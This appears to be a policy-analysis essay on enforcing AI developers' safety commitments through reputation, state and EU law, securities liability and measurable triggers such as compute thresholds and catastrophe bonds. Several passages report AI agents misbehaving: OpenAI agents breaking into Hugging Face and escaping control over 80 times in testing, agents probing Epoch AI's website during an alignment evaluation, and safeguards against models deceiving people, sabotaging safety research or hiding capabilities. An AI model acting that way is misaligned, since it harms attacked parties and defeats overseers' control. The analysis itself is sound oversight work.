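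### What trust is worth

Let V be the value of trust to a developer in each year, meaning its profit when people believe its promises minus its profit when they don't. Let δ (delta) be the weight it puts on the next year. At δ = 0.9, a gain next year counts for 90 percent of the same gain today. A developer that loses trust for good loses δV next year, δ²V the year after, and so on:

L = δV + δ²V + δ³V + … = δV / (1 − δ)

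If V is 2 and δ is 0.9, L is 1.8 ÷ 0.1 = 18.

Baker and colleagues point out that the weight δ can also reflect the chance that the relationship will continue. A value of 0.9 would fit a perfectly patient developer that sees a 10 percent chance each year that trust will stop mattering to it. The table keeps V at 2 and assumes that a developer keeps a promise only if it loses no more by keeping it than it expects to lose by breaking it.

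| Weight on next year (δ) | Loss of trust (L) | Costliest promise it keeps if exposure is certain | Costliest promise it keeps if the chance of exposure is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 38 | 38 | 11.4 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 18 | 5.4 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 |

A developer that expects a decisive lead soon might have a δ of 0.5, because customers and governments would then need it more than it needed them. Even certain detection would not make this developer keep a promise that costs it 10. Trust would also have to be worth five times as much, or 10 a year. Reputation is therefore likely to be weakest when it matters most, since a model that could give a company a decisive lead is probably also unusually dangerous.

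Reputation can also fail abruptly. In one of Baker and colleagues' examples, a firm with a δ of about 0.95 can credibly promise a worker the full value of a good result. At 0.93 it can promise 89 percent of that value, but at 0.91 it can't credibly promise any bonus, because a bonus small enough for the firm to keep paying would motivate too little work to make the relationship worthwhile. Jonathan Levin showed in 2003 that the future value of a relationship has to cover the largest payment a promise could require. A safety policy may require little of a developer in most years, but if it could one day require a long pause, the developer's reputation has to be worth more than what the developer would lose by pausing.

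Outsiders can't observe δ, and a developer may have reason to mislead them about it. In *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, Halac (2012) considers an employer who privately knows how well it would do without the relationship. An employer with the bargaining power wants to understate this alternative so that the worker believes its promises and works hard, and then it wants to break those promises. A developer that privately expected to pull far ahead would likewise benefit from talking as though it would always need the public's trust.

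The value of trust, V, may also be small. Baker and colleagues found that a good enough enforceable contract can make every unenforceable promise unworkable, because a firm that breaks its word can fall back on the contract. A developer has a similar fallback if customers will buy the best model whatever they think of the company that makes it.

### Punishing on a noisy signal

Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a related problem in 1984 with a model of a cartel whose members have agreed to restrict output. The members can't see how much the others produce, only the market price, which falls if somebody cheats but also if demand is weak. To deter cheating, they have to start a price war whenever the price drops far enough. In the model nobody cheats, so every price war punishes honest firms.

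People who watch AI developers face the same difficulty. Suppose an honest developer has a 20 percent chance each year of looking bad, perhaps because of an ambiguous test result, and a dishonest one has a 60 percent chance. If outsiders permanently withdraw their trust whenever a developer looks bad, breaking a promise raises the chance of losing that trust by 40 percentage points. Trust is also worth less, because even an honest developer will probably lose it within a few years. The loss L falls from 18 to 1.8 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 6.4. The deterrent is 40 percent of that, about 2.6, so the developer wouldn't keep a promise that cost 3. If honest developers never looked bad, the deterrent would be 0.6 × 18 = 10.8.

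Outsiders could withdraw their trust for only three years. This would be fairer to honest developers, but the deterrent would fall to about 1.3. As long as the signal is noisy, outsiders must punish some honest developers or let some dishonest ones off, and they will probably do both.

Bad news about an AI developer often comes from the developer itself. Anthropic, for example, disclosed the eleven-month gap in its filters. If outsiders treated such an admission as harshly as a breach uncovered by someone else, developers would learn to admit less.

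### Why leave a promise vague?

Vague wording makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a developer is being honest. A developer that reads "significantly help" narrowly to avoid a delay may publish the same sentence as one that sincerely thinks its model falls short of that threshold. If vagueness cut a dishonest developer's chance of looking bad from 60 to 30 percent, the deterrent in the example would fall from 2.6 to about 0.6.

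Still, people sometimes have good reasons to leave terms vague. In *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* (1998), Bernheim and Whinston argue that when a court can't verify some of the parties' duties, it is often best to leave other, verifiable duties unspecified. A party that is free to withhold something can offer it as a reward for good conduct that no court could enforce.

*Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* (Sanga, 2017) tested this idea on executives' contracts at large American technology companies. California courts won't enforce an employee's promise not to join a competitor, while courts in most other states generally will. Even so, 26 percent of the California contracts included such a promise, compared with 85 percent elsewhere. The California contracts with the promise almost always paid severance in installments for as long as the executive stayed away from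 competitors. Courts probably wouldn't enforce those payments either, so the company could stop paying an executive who left for a rival. Elsewhere, companies typically paid an enforceable lump sum. Sanga's model suggests that arrangements like the California ones help only when the parties are moderately patient, because very patient parties don't need the contract and very impatient ones will break their word anyway.

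This is a poor defense of vague AI policies. In the California contracts, the company has discretion over its own payment and uses it to discipline the executive. In an AI policy, the developer has the discretion and is also the party whose breach nobody can prove. Bernheim and Whinston's argument would better support vagueness by a government, which could say that it will regulate lightly while developers behave responsibly, without specifying what would change its mind.

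A better argument for vagueness is that precise targets can backfire. Baker and colleagues recall that Sears, an American retailer, paid its car mechanics based on repair profits, and the mechanics misled customers into paying for unnecessary repairs. Lincoln Electric avoids some of this problem by paying a discretionary bonus that depends on managers' judgment of workers' dependability. But an AI developer with a vague policy judges its own dependability.

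### The record on White House pledges

The fullest scoring of companies' voluntary pledges covers promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. These included testing their models for dangers, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and labeling AI-generated content. The promises were mostly unconditional, so they should be easier to check than an if-then commitment.

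In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 15 original companies and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest.

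The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, while Apple scored 13. Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests for all the kinds of risk that the pledge listed. The average for protecting model weights was either 17 or 23 percent, depending on whether Palantir, a data analysis company, received no credit or full marks. The study reports both. At least ten companies scored zero for protecting model weights.

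A company could score zero without breaking its promise. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish evidence, and they have good reasons to keep security details private. The low score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, 34 percent, is more informative, because a reward scheme works only if people know about it, so a company that had one would want to publicize it. Eight companies scored zero on that commitment. High scores can also mislead. The average for labeling AI-generated audio and images was 92 percent, partly because companies that made no such models got the points automatically.

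The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent and the other ten companies 41 percent. Companies that get more public attention may have more reputation to protect, but these six may have planned to do much of this work anyway. Wang and colleagues could not tell how much the pledges had changed the companies' behavior. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the pledges, so a company that did nothing had little reason to expect exposure. The results are better evidence that outsiders often can't tell whether companies keep their pledges than that companies routinely break them.

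### Who punished Anthropic?

Anthropic's policy rewrite in February 2026 was a much clearer signal because the company announced that it was dropping its general promise to pause. Anyone could punish it for this without establishing what its models could do.

Some of the people who followed Anthropic most closely did withdraw their trust. Mowshowitz wrote that the company now had only "statements of intent", and complained that people had made major life decisions on the understanding that it would not push AI capabilities forward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, had no trust to withdraw, but said he would probably have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. Mowshowitz also promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at real cost to itself, so the company could still regain some trust.

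These critics have little direct power over Anthropic. Its employees have much more, but the public record shows them arguing about the change rather than leaving over it. Sam Bowman, a researcher there, wrote that the company had misjudged how favorable the political environment would be, and that the new commitments still carried some weight. Job candidates could punish the company by working elsewhere, but it is unclear whether fewer people have applied.

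There is also no good public evidence that customers left. A customer that left would give up a product it liked, and its departure alone would make almost no difference to Anthropic. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026), a trade newsletter article, notes that the company had secured $30 billion in new funding around that time. The investors may have agreed to this before they knew about the rewrite, so the funding is weak evidence of how they reacted.

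The US government punished Anthropic severely that month, but for rejecting the Pentagon's proposed terms. According to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. The defense secretary also announced that his department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and declared that military contractors could not do business with it. Anthropic called this "retaliatory and punitive". Officials evidently had the power to impose a large loss on the company. But a reputation for keeping safety promises is valuable only with people who want those promises kept, and in this case the people with the most power over Anthropic wanted something different.

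The visible penalty for the rewrite was therefore mostly embarrassment and a loss of trust among people who care about AI safety. Karnofsky would prefer an even smaller penalty. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening a promise, because he worries that companies will otherwise be afraid to admit mistakes. But if people did this consistently, a developer would face no penalty for breaking a promise whenever it had a plausible argument for doing so. Habryka's position is more convincing. He thought Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy and should still be held accountable for having promised it. Companies could then correct a bad promise but would still have a reason to be careful about what they promise.

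### Public goals inside the company

More importantly, Karnofsky claims that a public goal can change a company's behavior even if the company grades itself and the only penalty for failure is embarrassment. He thinks the old policy worked mainly because everyone at Anthropic knew that its leaders had publicly backed a goal. Anyone whose work endangered the goal would meet resistance from colleagues and might have to answer to senior managers. An employee who missed it could expect annoyed leaders and a worse performance review.

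Karnofsky's best example is the work on jailbreak resistance, which means stopping users from tricking models into giving dangerous help. This required better filters, which engineers had to fit into Anthropic's products and keep cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partner companies that offered the models to use the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and different views about what was dangerous, but Karnofsky says they worked together because of the public goal.

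Anthropic also published a report explaining why its safeguards met its standard. When someone proposed weakening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. This made the filters harder to weaken but still allowed changes that were worth making.

Reputation is more likely to enforce a commitment inside a company than outside it. Colleagues work together for years and can see much of what outsiders can't, so both δ and the chance of exposure are higher. But this only helps with goals that staff think they can reach. When Anthropic began preparing to protect its models against state-backed thieves, Karnofsky found the goals "daunting and abstract", and the urgency disappeared. He compares the new roadmap to trying to beat a personal best, which will probably make a runner faster than trying to set a world record would.

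The jailbreak work doesn't isolate the effect of embarrassment, because Anthropic did it under the old policy, which could have required the company to hold back a model if the safeguards weren't ready. Karnofsky, who helped replace that policy, has an interest in believing that the threat of a pause contributed little. He also isn't sure the work deserved all the effort it received. Embarrassment can only prevent failures that somebody is likely to notice, and despite all this attention to the filters, Anthropic took months to discover a gap in them.

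## Enforcement by statute and securities law

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has required companies that train the largest AI models and earn more than $500 million a year to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If a company doesn't follow its framework, a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

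SB 53 makes a developer's safety commitments enforceable, but the developer still decides what triggers them. The law requires a framework to describe how the company defines its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it applies safeguards, but doesn't set any thresholds or safeguards. A company can also change its framework without anyone's consent, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. This publication requirement is still an improvement, since Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why.

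The developer first decides whether its model has met a trigger. If the attorney general sues, a judge may have to decide the same question, and the company's wording affects how much the judge can review. If a framework requires safeguards when a model "can significantly help" a novice make a weapon, the judge can hear experts on whether the model can do so. If the framework requires safeguards when "we determine" that the model can, the judge may be able to ask only whether the company made that determination, and perhaps whether it acted honestly. Anthropic's July 2026 test for automated research uses the second kind of wording.

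SB 53 gives the state several sources of evidence. Developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. They may redact what they publish, but they must keep the unredacted versions for five years, so a court could later read the redacted passages. Employees who work on the most serious risks can report suspected violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. However, most of this evidence is the developer's own assessment, and the law gives officials no right to test a model themselves.

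SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework. It excuses statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. When it is unclear whether a trigger has been met, this protects most sincere denials. The excuse doesn't apply to the duty to comply with the framework, so a developer that honestly misread its own trigger could still be fined for failing to add the required safeguards.

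SB 53 gives outside evaluators a limited role. A framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and the published summaries must state how far such evaluators were involved. But the law gives them no part in deciding whether a trigger has been met. The California Legislature told the Department of Technology to aim for definitions of covered companies and models that "are verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer", but it set no such requirement for the thresholds inside a framework.

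### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and places similar duties on developers of the same size. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature first passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have judged the danger directly, whatever the developer's framework required. Lawmakers dropped that ban in amendments agreed with the governor.

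Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. They will add little to the procedural review that Anthropic already commissions if auditors check only that the company ran the tests it listed. Auditors who can question whether the results support the company's determination could find that it missed a trigger, though the company still writes the triggers.

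The European Union requires a framework and also regulates its content. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The code calls for measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, and for criteria to decide which risks are acceptable. Signatories should proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable under those criteria.

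The developer still chooses the tiers and makes the first determination. But the AI Office can demand documents and, if they are not enough, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. By comparison, the maximum fine under California's SB 53 is less than 18 hours of revenue for even the smallest company the law covers.

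| Law | Who writes the trigger | Who can decide that a model met it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | The developer, or a court if the attorney general sues | Published summaries, reports to the state, employees' reports, subpoenaed files |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | The developer, or a court if the attorney general sues | Published framework, incident reports, files obtained in an investigation |
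| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | The developer, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Records that the auditor examines |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, within the code's criteria | The developer, though the AI Office can reject its judgment | Reports to the AI Office, documents it demands, its own tests of the model |

The American laws may not last in their present form. A federal law could preempt SB 53, and Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic support a comprehensive AI bill now before Congress. Disclosure laws are also being challenged in court. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, argues that a different California law violates the right to free speech by making developers summarize their training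 data. Legal experts worry that an appeals court ruling in that case could undermine disclosure laws across the country.

### What OpenAI's cyber clause required

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it was treating as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and redirected suspicious traffic to a less capable model. These safeguards protect against people misusing the model. The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against the model misbehaving on its own, by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do, and that OpenAI had left them out.

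Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports both sides' arguments and the state's response.

| | Position |
|---|---|
| The framework's clause, as Nolan summarizes it | A model with high cybersecurity risk needs special safeguards against its own misbehavior |
| The Midas Project's reading | High cyber capability is enough to require these safeguards, and OpenAI released the model without them |
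| OpenAI's reading | The safeguards are required only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, which this model lacked |
| The attorney general's office | It was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but would not confirm or deny an investigation |

OpenAI said its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

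The choice of reading determines what the state would have to prove. If high cyber capability is enough, OpenAI has already conceded that the trigger was met by treating the model as High, and a judge only has to interpret a sentence and check whether the safeguards were in place. If the trigger also requires autonomy, the state has to prove autonomy too, which OpenAI itself could not measure definitively and assessed using substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

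OpenAI also handled uncertainty differently in the two halves of its trigger. It acknowledged in the model's system card that it had no definitive evidence of High cyber capability, but it applied the misuse safeguards anyway. It treated the lack of demonstrated autonomy, however, as a reason to leave safeguards out. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, the two readings would probably have led to the same safeguards.

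OpenAI's admission that its text was ambiguous weakens its claim that the watchdog misread it. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the clause before the release and publishing a justification within 30 days. Its failure to do so suggests that it sincerely believed its reading or hadn't noticed the problem, rather than that it planned to evade the law. Because companies can amend their frameworks this way, the duty to comply is easiest to enforce against a company that forgets to do so in time. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's minimum requirement as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it.

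### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

The California Attorney General did sue OpenAI nine months later, over the July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on two older laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances, and doesn't list SB 53 with them. In the introduction, the state accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with "its own internal policies" and of misleading people about how securely it tested its models, but doesn't name the Preparedness Framework. Because the unfair competition law also covers practices that are unlawful under other statutes, the state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its unfair competition claim.

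Critics had already suggested an argument based on the framework. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted Calvin and Johnston as saying that the models involved appeared to have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking, which would have required stronger safeguards before development continued. To win on that argument, the state would have to show that the models met OpenAI's definition of "Critical". A nuisance claim can rely more on what the agents did, and the company they attacked can testify about that.

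The older laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides only for a fine. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the state wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations could match SB 53's maximum for one. A company with millions of users could owe far more if a court counted each misled customer separately.

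OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that it had cooperated constructively. The California Attorney General disputes that it cooperated constructively, alleging that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. According to the complaint, OpenAI did tell the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A subpoena is stronger than a reviewer's invitation, but if these allegations are right, a determined developer can still slow access to the evidence.

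### Precise rules and later judgment

Vague wording can be a reasonable choice rather than an attempt to escape a duty. Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist, compared rules with standards in 1992. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule in advance, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court works out the content after someone has acted. Rules take more work to write but less to follow and apply, so they are most worthwhile when the same situation comes up often, as on a highway. Leading developers release only a few major models a year, and each can do new things, so Kaplow's argument gives some support to standards for AI.

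Robert Scott and George Triantis applied similar reasoning to contracts in 2006. Parties can spend money on drafting a precise term or on litigating a vague one later. Suppose a precise definition of "significantly help" would require $5 million of research, while a court case over a vague one would cost $20 million but have only a 10 percent chance of happening. The vague term would then cost $2 million on average. By then, the court might also know much more about the model than anyone did when the company wrote the policy.

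This defense of vagueness depends on a neutral court deciding what the term means. In a framework, the developer interprets the term first, and its interpretation stands unless the attorney general sues and wins. The developer also chose the vague term alone, whereas both parties to a contract have to accept one. If a catastrophe happens before the court rules, fining the company won't reverse it.

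Scott and Triantis note that parties can affect a later court case by choosing who has to prove what. When the evidence is evenly balanced, whoever has the burden of proof loses. SB 53 doesn't shift this burden for triggers, so the state would ordinarily have to prove that a developer failed to follow its framework. It does shift the burden in retaliation cases. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the company must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. The legislature could have required developers to justify their determinations in the same way, which would have made vague triggers much less useful to them.

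### The incentive to write vaguely

If the law punishes a developer for breaking its framework but not for writing a vague one, the developer has a reason to write vaguely. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a developer will want to release a model without the safeguards its framework calls for. If it does, a court would find a violation 90 percent of the time under a precise trigger and 20 percent under a vague one. With a $1 million fine, the expected penalty is $270,000 under the precise trigger and $60,000 under the vague one. Vagueness therefore saves the developer $210,000 on average, which hardly matters to a large company. With a $600 million fine, it saves $126 million. Raising the fine makes breaches more expensive but also makes vague drafting more valuable, unless a regulator can reject the text, as the EU's AI Office can.

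It is too early to say whether developers have responded this way. Stelling and colleagues found a lot of vague language in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so companies were evidently writing vaguely even without the threat of a fine. They also noted that it was still legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53.

Anthropic removed its general promise to pause in February 2026, eight weeks after the law took effect. The timing fits the theory, but Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite a year earlier, about seven months before California's governor signed SB 53. Anthropic's later changes to its research threshold are also mixed evidence. In July it defined doubled progress more exactly, but it still made the trigger depend on its own determination. In August, OpenAI decided to rewrite its framework following the Hugging Face attack, so the law was at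 most one of several reasons.

Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic can therefore argue that SB 53 requires it to comply only with the compliance framework. A court might disagree, because the law defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which appears to describe the Responsible Scaling Policy too. Even if the duty to comply doesn't cover that policy, the ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk probably does.

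There is a reasonable case for having two documents, because a cautious lawyer might advise the company to delete its ambitious goals if they all became legally binding. But the public may hear mostly about the more demanding document, while the state can enforce only the more modest one. A company that has two documents should state beside each promise whether a court can enforce it.

### Statements to investors

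Securities law can make a false statement about a threshold much more expensive for a company if investors rely on it. When a company sells shares to the public, Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated an important fact or left out one that investors needed to avoid being misled. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Companies that raise money privately can also be liable for fraud, but investors generally have to show that the company knew the truth or recklessly ignored it.

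Suppose a developer sells $20 billion of shares after falsely denying that it has met a threshold, and the shares lose 10 percent of their value when the truth comes out. Investors could claim up to $2 billion, which is 2,000 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. Their lawyers would also have a financial reason to look for evidence that the denial was false.

A trigger that depends on judgment makes such a case harder to win. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. If a prospectus put an acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", as Anthropic's public Risk Report did in August, and the company privately thought a higher figure plausible, that would raise the question of whether the omission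 misled investors.

Listing every possible risk also doesn't fully protect a company. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, a federal appeals court held that describing a risk as merely possible can mislead investors if it has already happened. Anthropic first told investors that it might miss an acceleration. A week later it told them that it had missed one before, perhaps because an investor's lawyer would have used the ruling to challenge the earlier wording.

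Section 11 compensates investors for losses on their shares, not people harmed by a dangerous model. A developer can disclose that it has met a threshold, sell its shares and continue as before. If investors expect the danger to fall mainly on other people, the disclosure may not lower the share price.

Other people can use what a company tells its investors, though. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law, which, unlike SB 53, they could try to enforce themselves. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning, in its amended prospectus, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic had a strong legal reason to warn investors, and within days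 the groups used the warning to argue that a court should stop the company.

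## Triggers that anyone can measure

SB 53 lets developers interpret their own danger thresholds, but it uses much plainer conditions to define whom it covers. It applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A court could apply either number without an expert on biological weapons. Developers could write their own commitments the same way, requiring a safeguard or a delay at a certain amount of computing, on a certain date or at a certain test score. This would leave them much less freedom to interpret the trigger. But these triggers don't measure danger directly, so they will sometimes apply to a safe model or miss a dangerous one.

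| Trigger | Who holds the data | How a developer could avoid it | How well it tracks danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer; chip suppliers and cloud companies hold part | Train more efficiently, copy a larger model, or do more computing when the model runs | Roughly, and less well each year |
| Calendar date | Everyone | Only by amending the promise | Hardly at all |
| Published test score | Anyone who can run the model on the test | Train the model to miss some questions | Fairly well, until developers aim at the score or models approach full marks |
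| Reported incidents | The developer, the victim or both | Look less hard, or report less | Well, but only after something has gone wrong |
| Spending | The developer and its auditors | Shift costs to a partner or another year | Roughly, like compute |

Dates are most useful for duties that a developer should perform anyway. Anthropic's promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months is a date trigger, and anyone can tell when a report is late. Spending is also fairly easy to check, because auditors examine companies' accounts. But chips get cheaper, so a fixed sum buys more computing every year. California's revenue test would not cover a well-funded startup with no customers, however dangerous its model was.

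Incident triggers come closest to measuring harm. *Our latest work*, from the research organization Epoch AI, lists a November 2026 report on three events in which AI agents probed Epoch AI's website during another company's alignment evaluation. Epoch AI could report these events without a developer's permission because its own website was the target. Outsiders usually don't find out when agents misbehave only on a developer's own computers. If each loss of control that OpenAI reported to California had required a pause, OpenAI would have had a reason to watch its agents less closely. An incident trigger therefore works best when victims can report incidents themselves, or when hiding an incident would hurt a developer more than admitting it.

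### Computing power

Training compute is the most common measurable trigger in law. Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's figure is 10²⁶, and a former US executive order required reports at the same level.

A developer can estimate compute before training starts, so a compute trigger can take effect before a dangerous model exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests of dangerous capabilities cannot account for every risk. A biology test finds only the dangers its designers thought of, while a compute threshold applies to a large model whatever its dangers are.

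Compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁵ after about two years. At the fastest rate, this would take less than seven months.

Developers can also add capability after the main training run. A model may do better if it uses more computing when answering, either to reason for longer or to make many attempts at a problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may require only 10²⁴ in a model that uses this extra computing. None of the legal thresholds the paper surveys counts computing at the time of use.

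Developers can also stay below a compute threshold by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) or by fine-tuning an existing model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). California adds the compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run. This stops a developer from splitting one large project into two smaller ones, but it does little about distillation or models that use a lot of compute when they run.

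The figures may not be reliable either. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that companies may not disclose, or even track, exactly how much compute their models used. Outsiders can estimate it from chip purchases and electricity use, probably well enough to tell 10²⁴ from 10²⁶ but not to settle a dispute over a model just below the threshold.

A compute trigger would also have given no special warning of Anthropic's acceleration, one of the most important changes of 2026. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for it.

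Toh and Jain therefore recommend using compute as "a floor, not a ceiling". A large training run would bring a model under stricter rules, but a small one wouldn't by itself exempt it. A regulator can also lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. The European Commission can do this without full parliamentary approval. Someone other than the developer then has to judge how far to lower it.

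### Bonds that pay on a measurement

Insurers have long used crude triggers. Ordinary insurance pays after someone has assessed the damage, which can take months and end in an argument. A catastrophe bond pays when a measurement meets a set condition. Investors put up money and earn interest, but they lose some or all of the money if, for example, a hurricane of a certain strength passes through a certain area. Payment can be fast because nobody has to agree on the damage. But the measurement may miss a disaster or trigger a payment when there was little damage, a mismatch insurers call basis risk.

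In 2024 the World Bank issued a bond that gave Jamaica $150 million of storm cover. That July, Hurricane Beryl passed close to the island's south coast and did serious damage, but it did not meet the bond's conditions, so Jamaica received nothing. Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025. According to the World Bank (2025), an independent firm, AIR Worldwide, found that the storm's central pressure and path met the conditions for a full payout. The World Bank announced this on 7 November, ten days after landfall.

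Beryl shows the basis risk, but not that the bond was badly designed. Insurance Journal's *Jamaica Catastrophe Bond Headed for Full Payout After Hurricane, World Bank Says* (2025) explains that the bond was for only the most extreme events, and that Jamaica had other layers of insurance. After Melissa, a regional insurance fund paid Jamaica nearly $92 million, including $21.1 million under a separate policy for heavy rain, as another World Bank (2025) article reports. Jamaica evidently still thought the bond worth having, since a replacement issued in May 2026 provides $200 million of cover over four hurricane seasons, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026).

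The World Bank's pandemic bonds worked less well. World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) sets out the terms. In 2017 the bank arranged up to $425 million of cover for the world's poorest countries, $320 million of it in bonds and the rest in similar contracts with insurers. For a coronavirus the most it could pay was $195.84 million. Before it paid anything, an outbreak had to meet all of these conditions:

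- At least 12 weeks had passed since it started.
- There were at least 250 cases in the running total, and more than 20 percent of all cases were confirmed.
- At least 250 people had died in countries eligible for World Bank lending.
- It had spread to more than one country, with at least 20 deaths in each.
- Cases in those countries were growing exponentially.

AIR Worldwide checked the last condition using two weeks of data at a time and took three more days to report. Covid-19 first met that condition in the period that began on 31 March 2020.

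| Date in 2020 | Event | Reported cases in the poorest countries |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Start of the period in which the outbreak met the growth condition | 4,653 |
| 17 April | AIR Worldwide reports that the outbreak has met every condition | |
| 24 April | | 35,195 |
| 27 April | A steering body divides the full $195.84 million among 64 countries | |
| 30 September | The last of the money has reached them | |

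The case counts come from the World Bank (2020), which gives the lower one as the count when the outbreak met all the conditions and puts it at 0.62 percent of cases worldwide. That percentage implies about 750,000 cases worldwide, which fits the end of March, not 17 April. The bank could fairly say that the trigger had caught the pandemic early in these countries, but reported cases there had risen more than sevenfold by the time the money was allocated.

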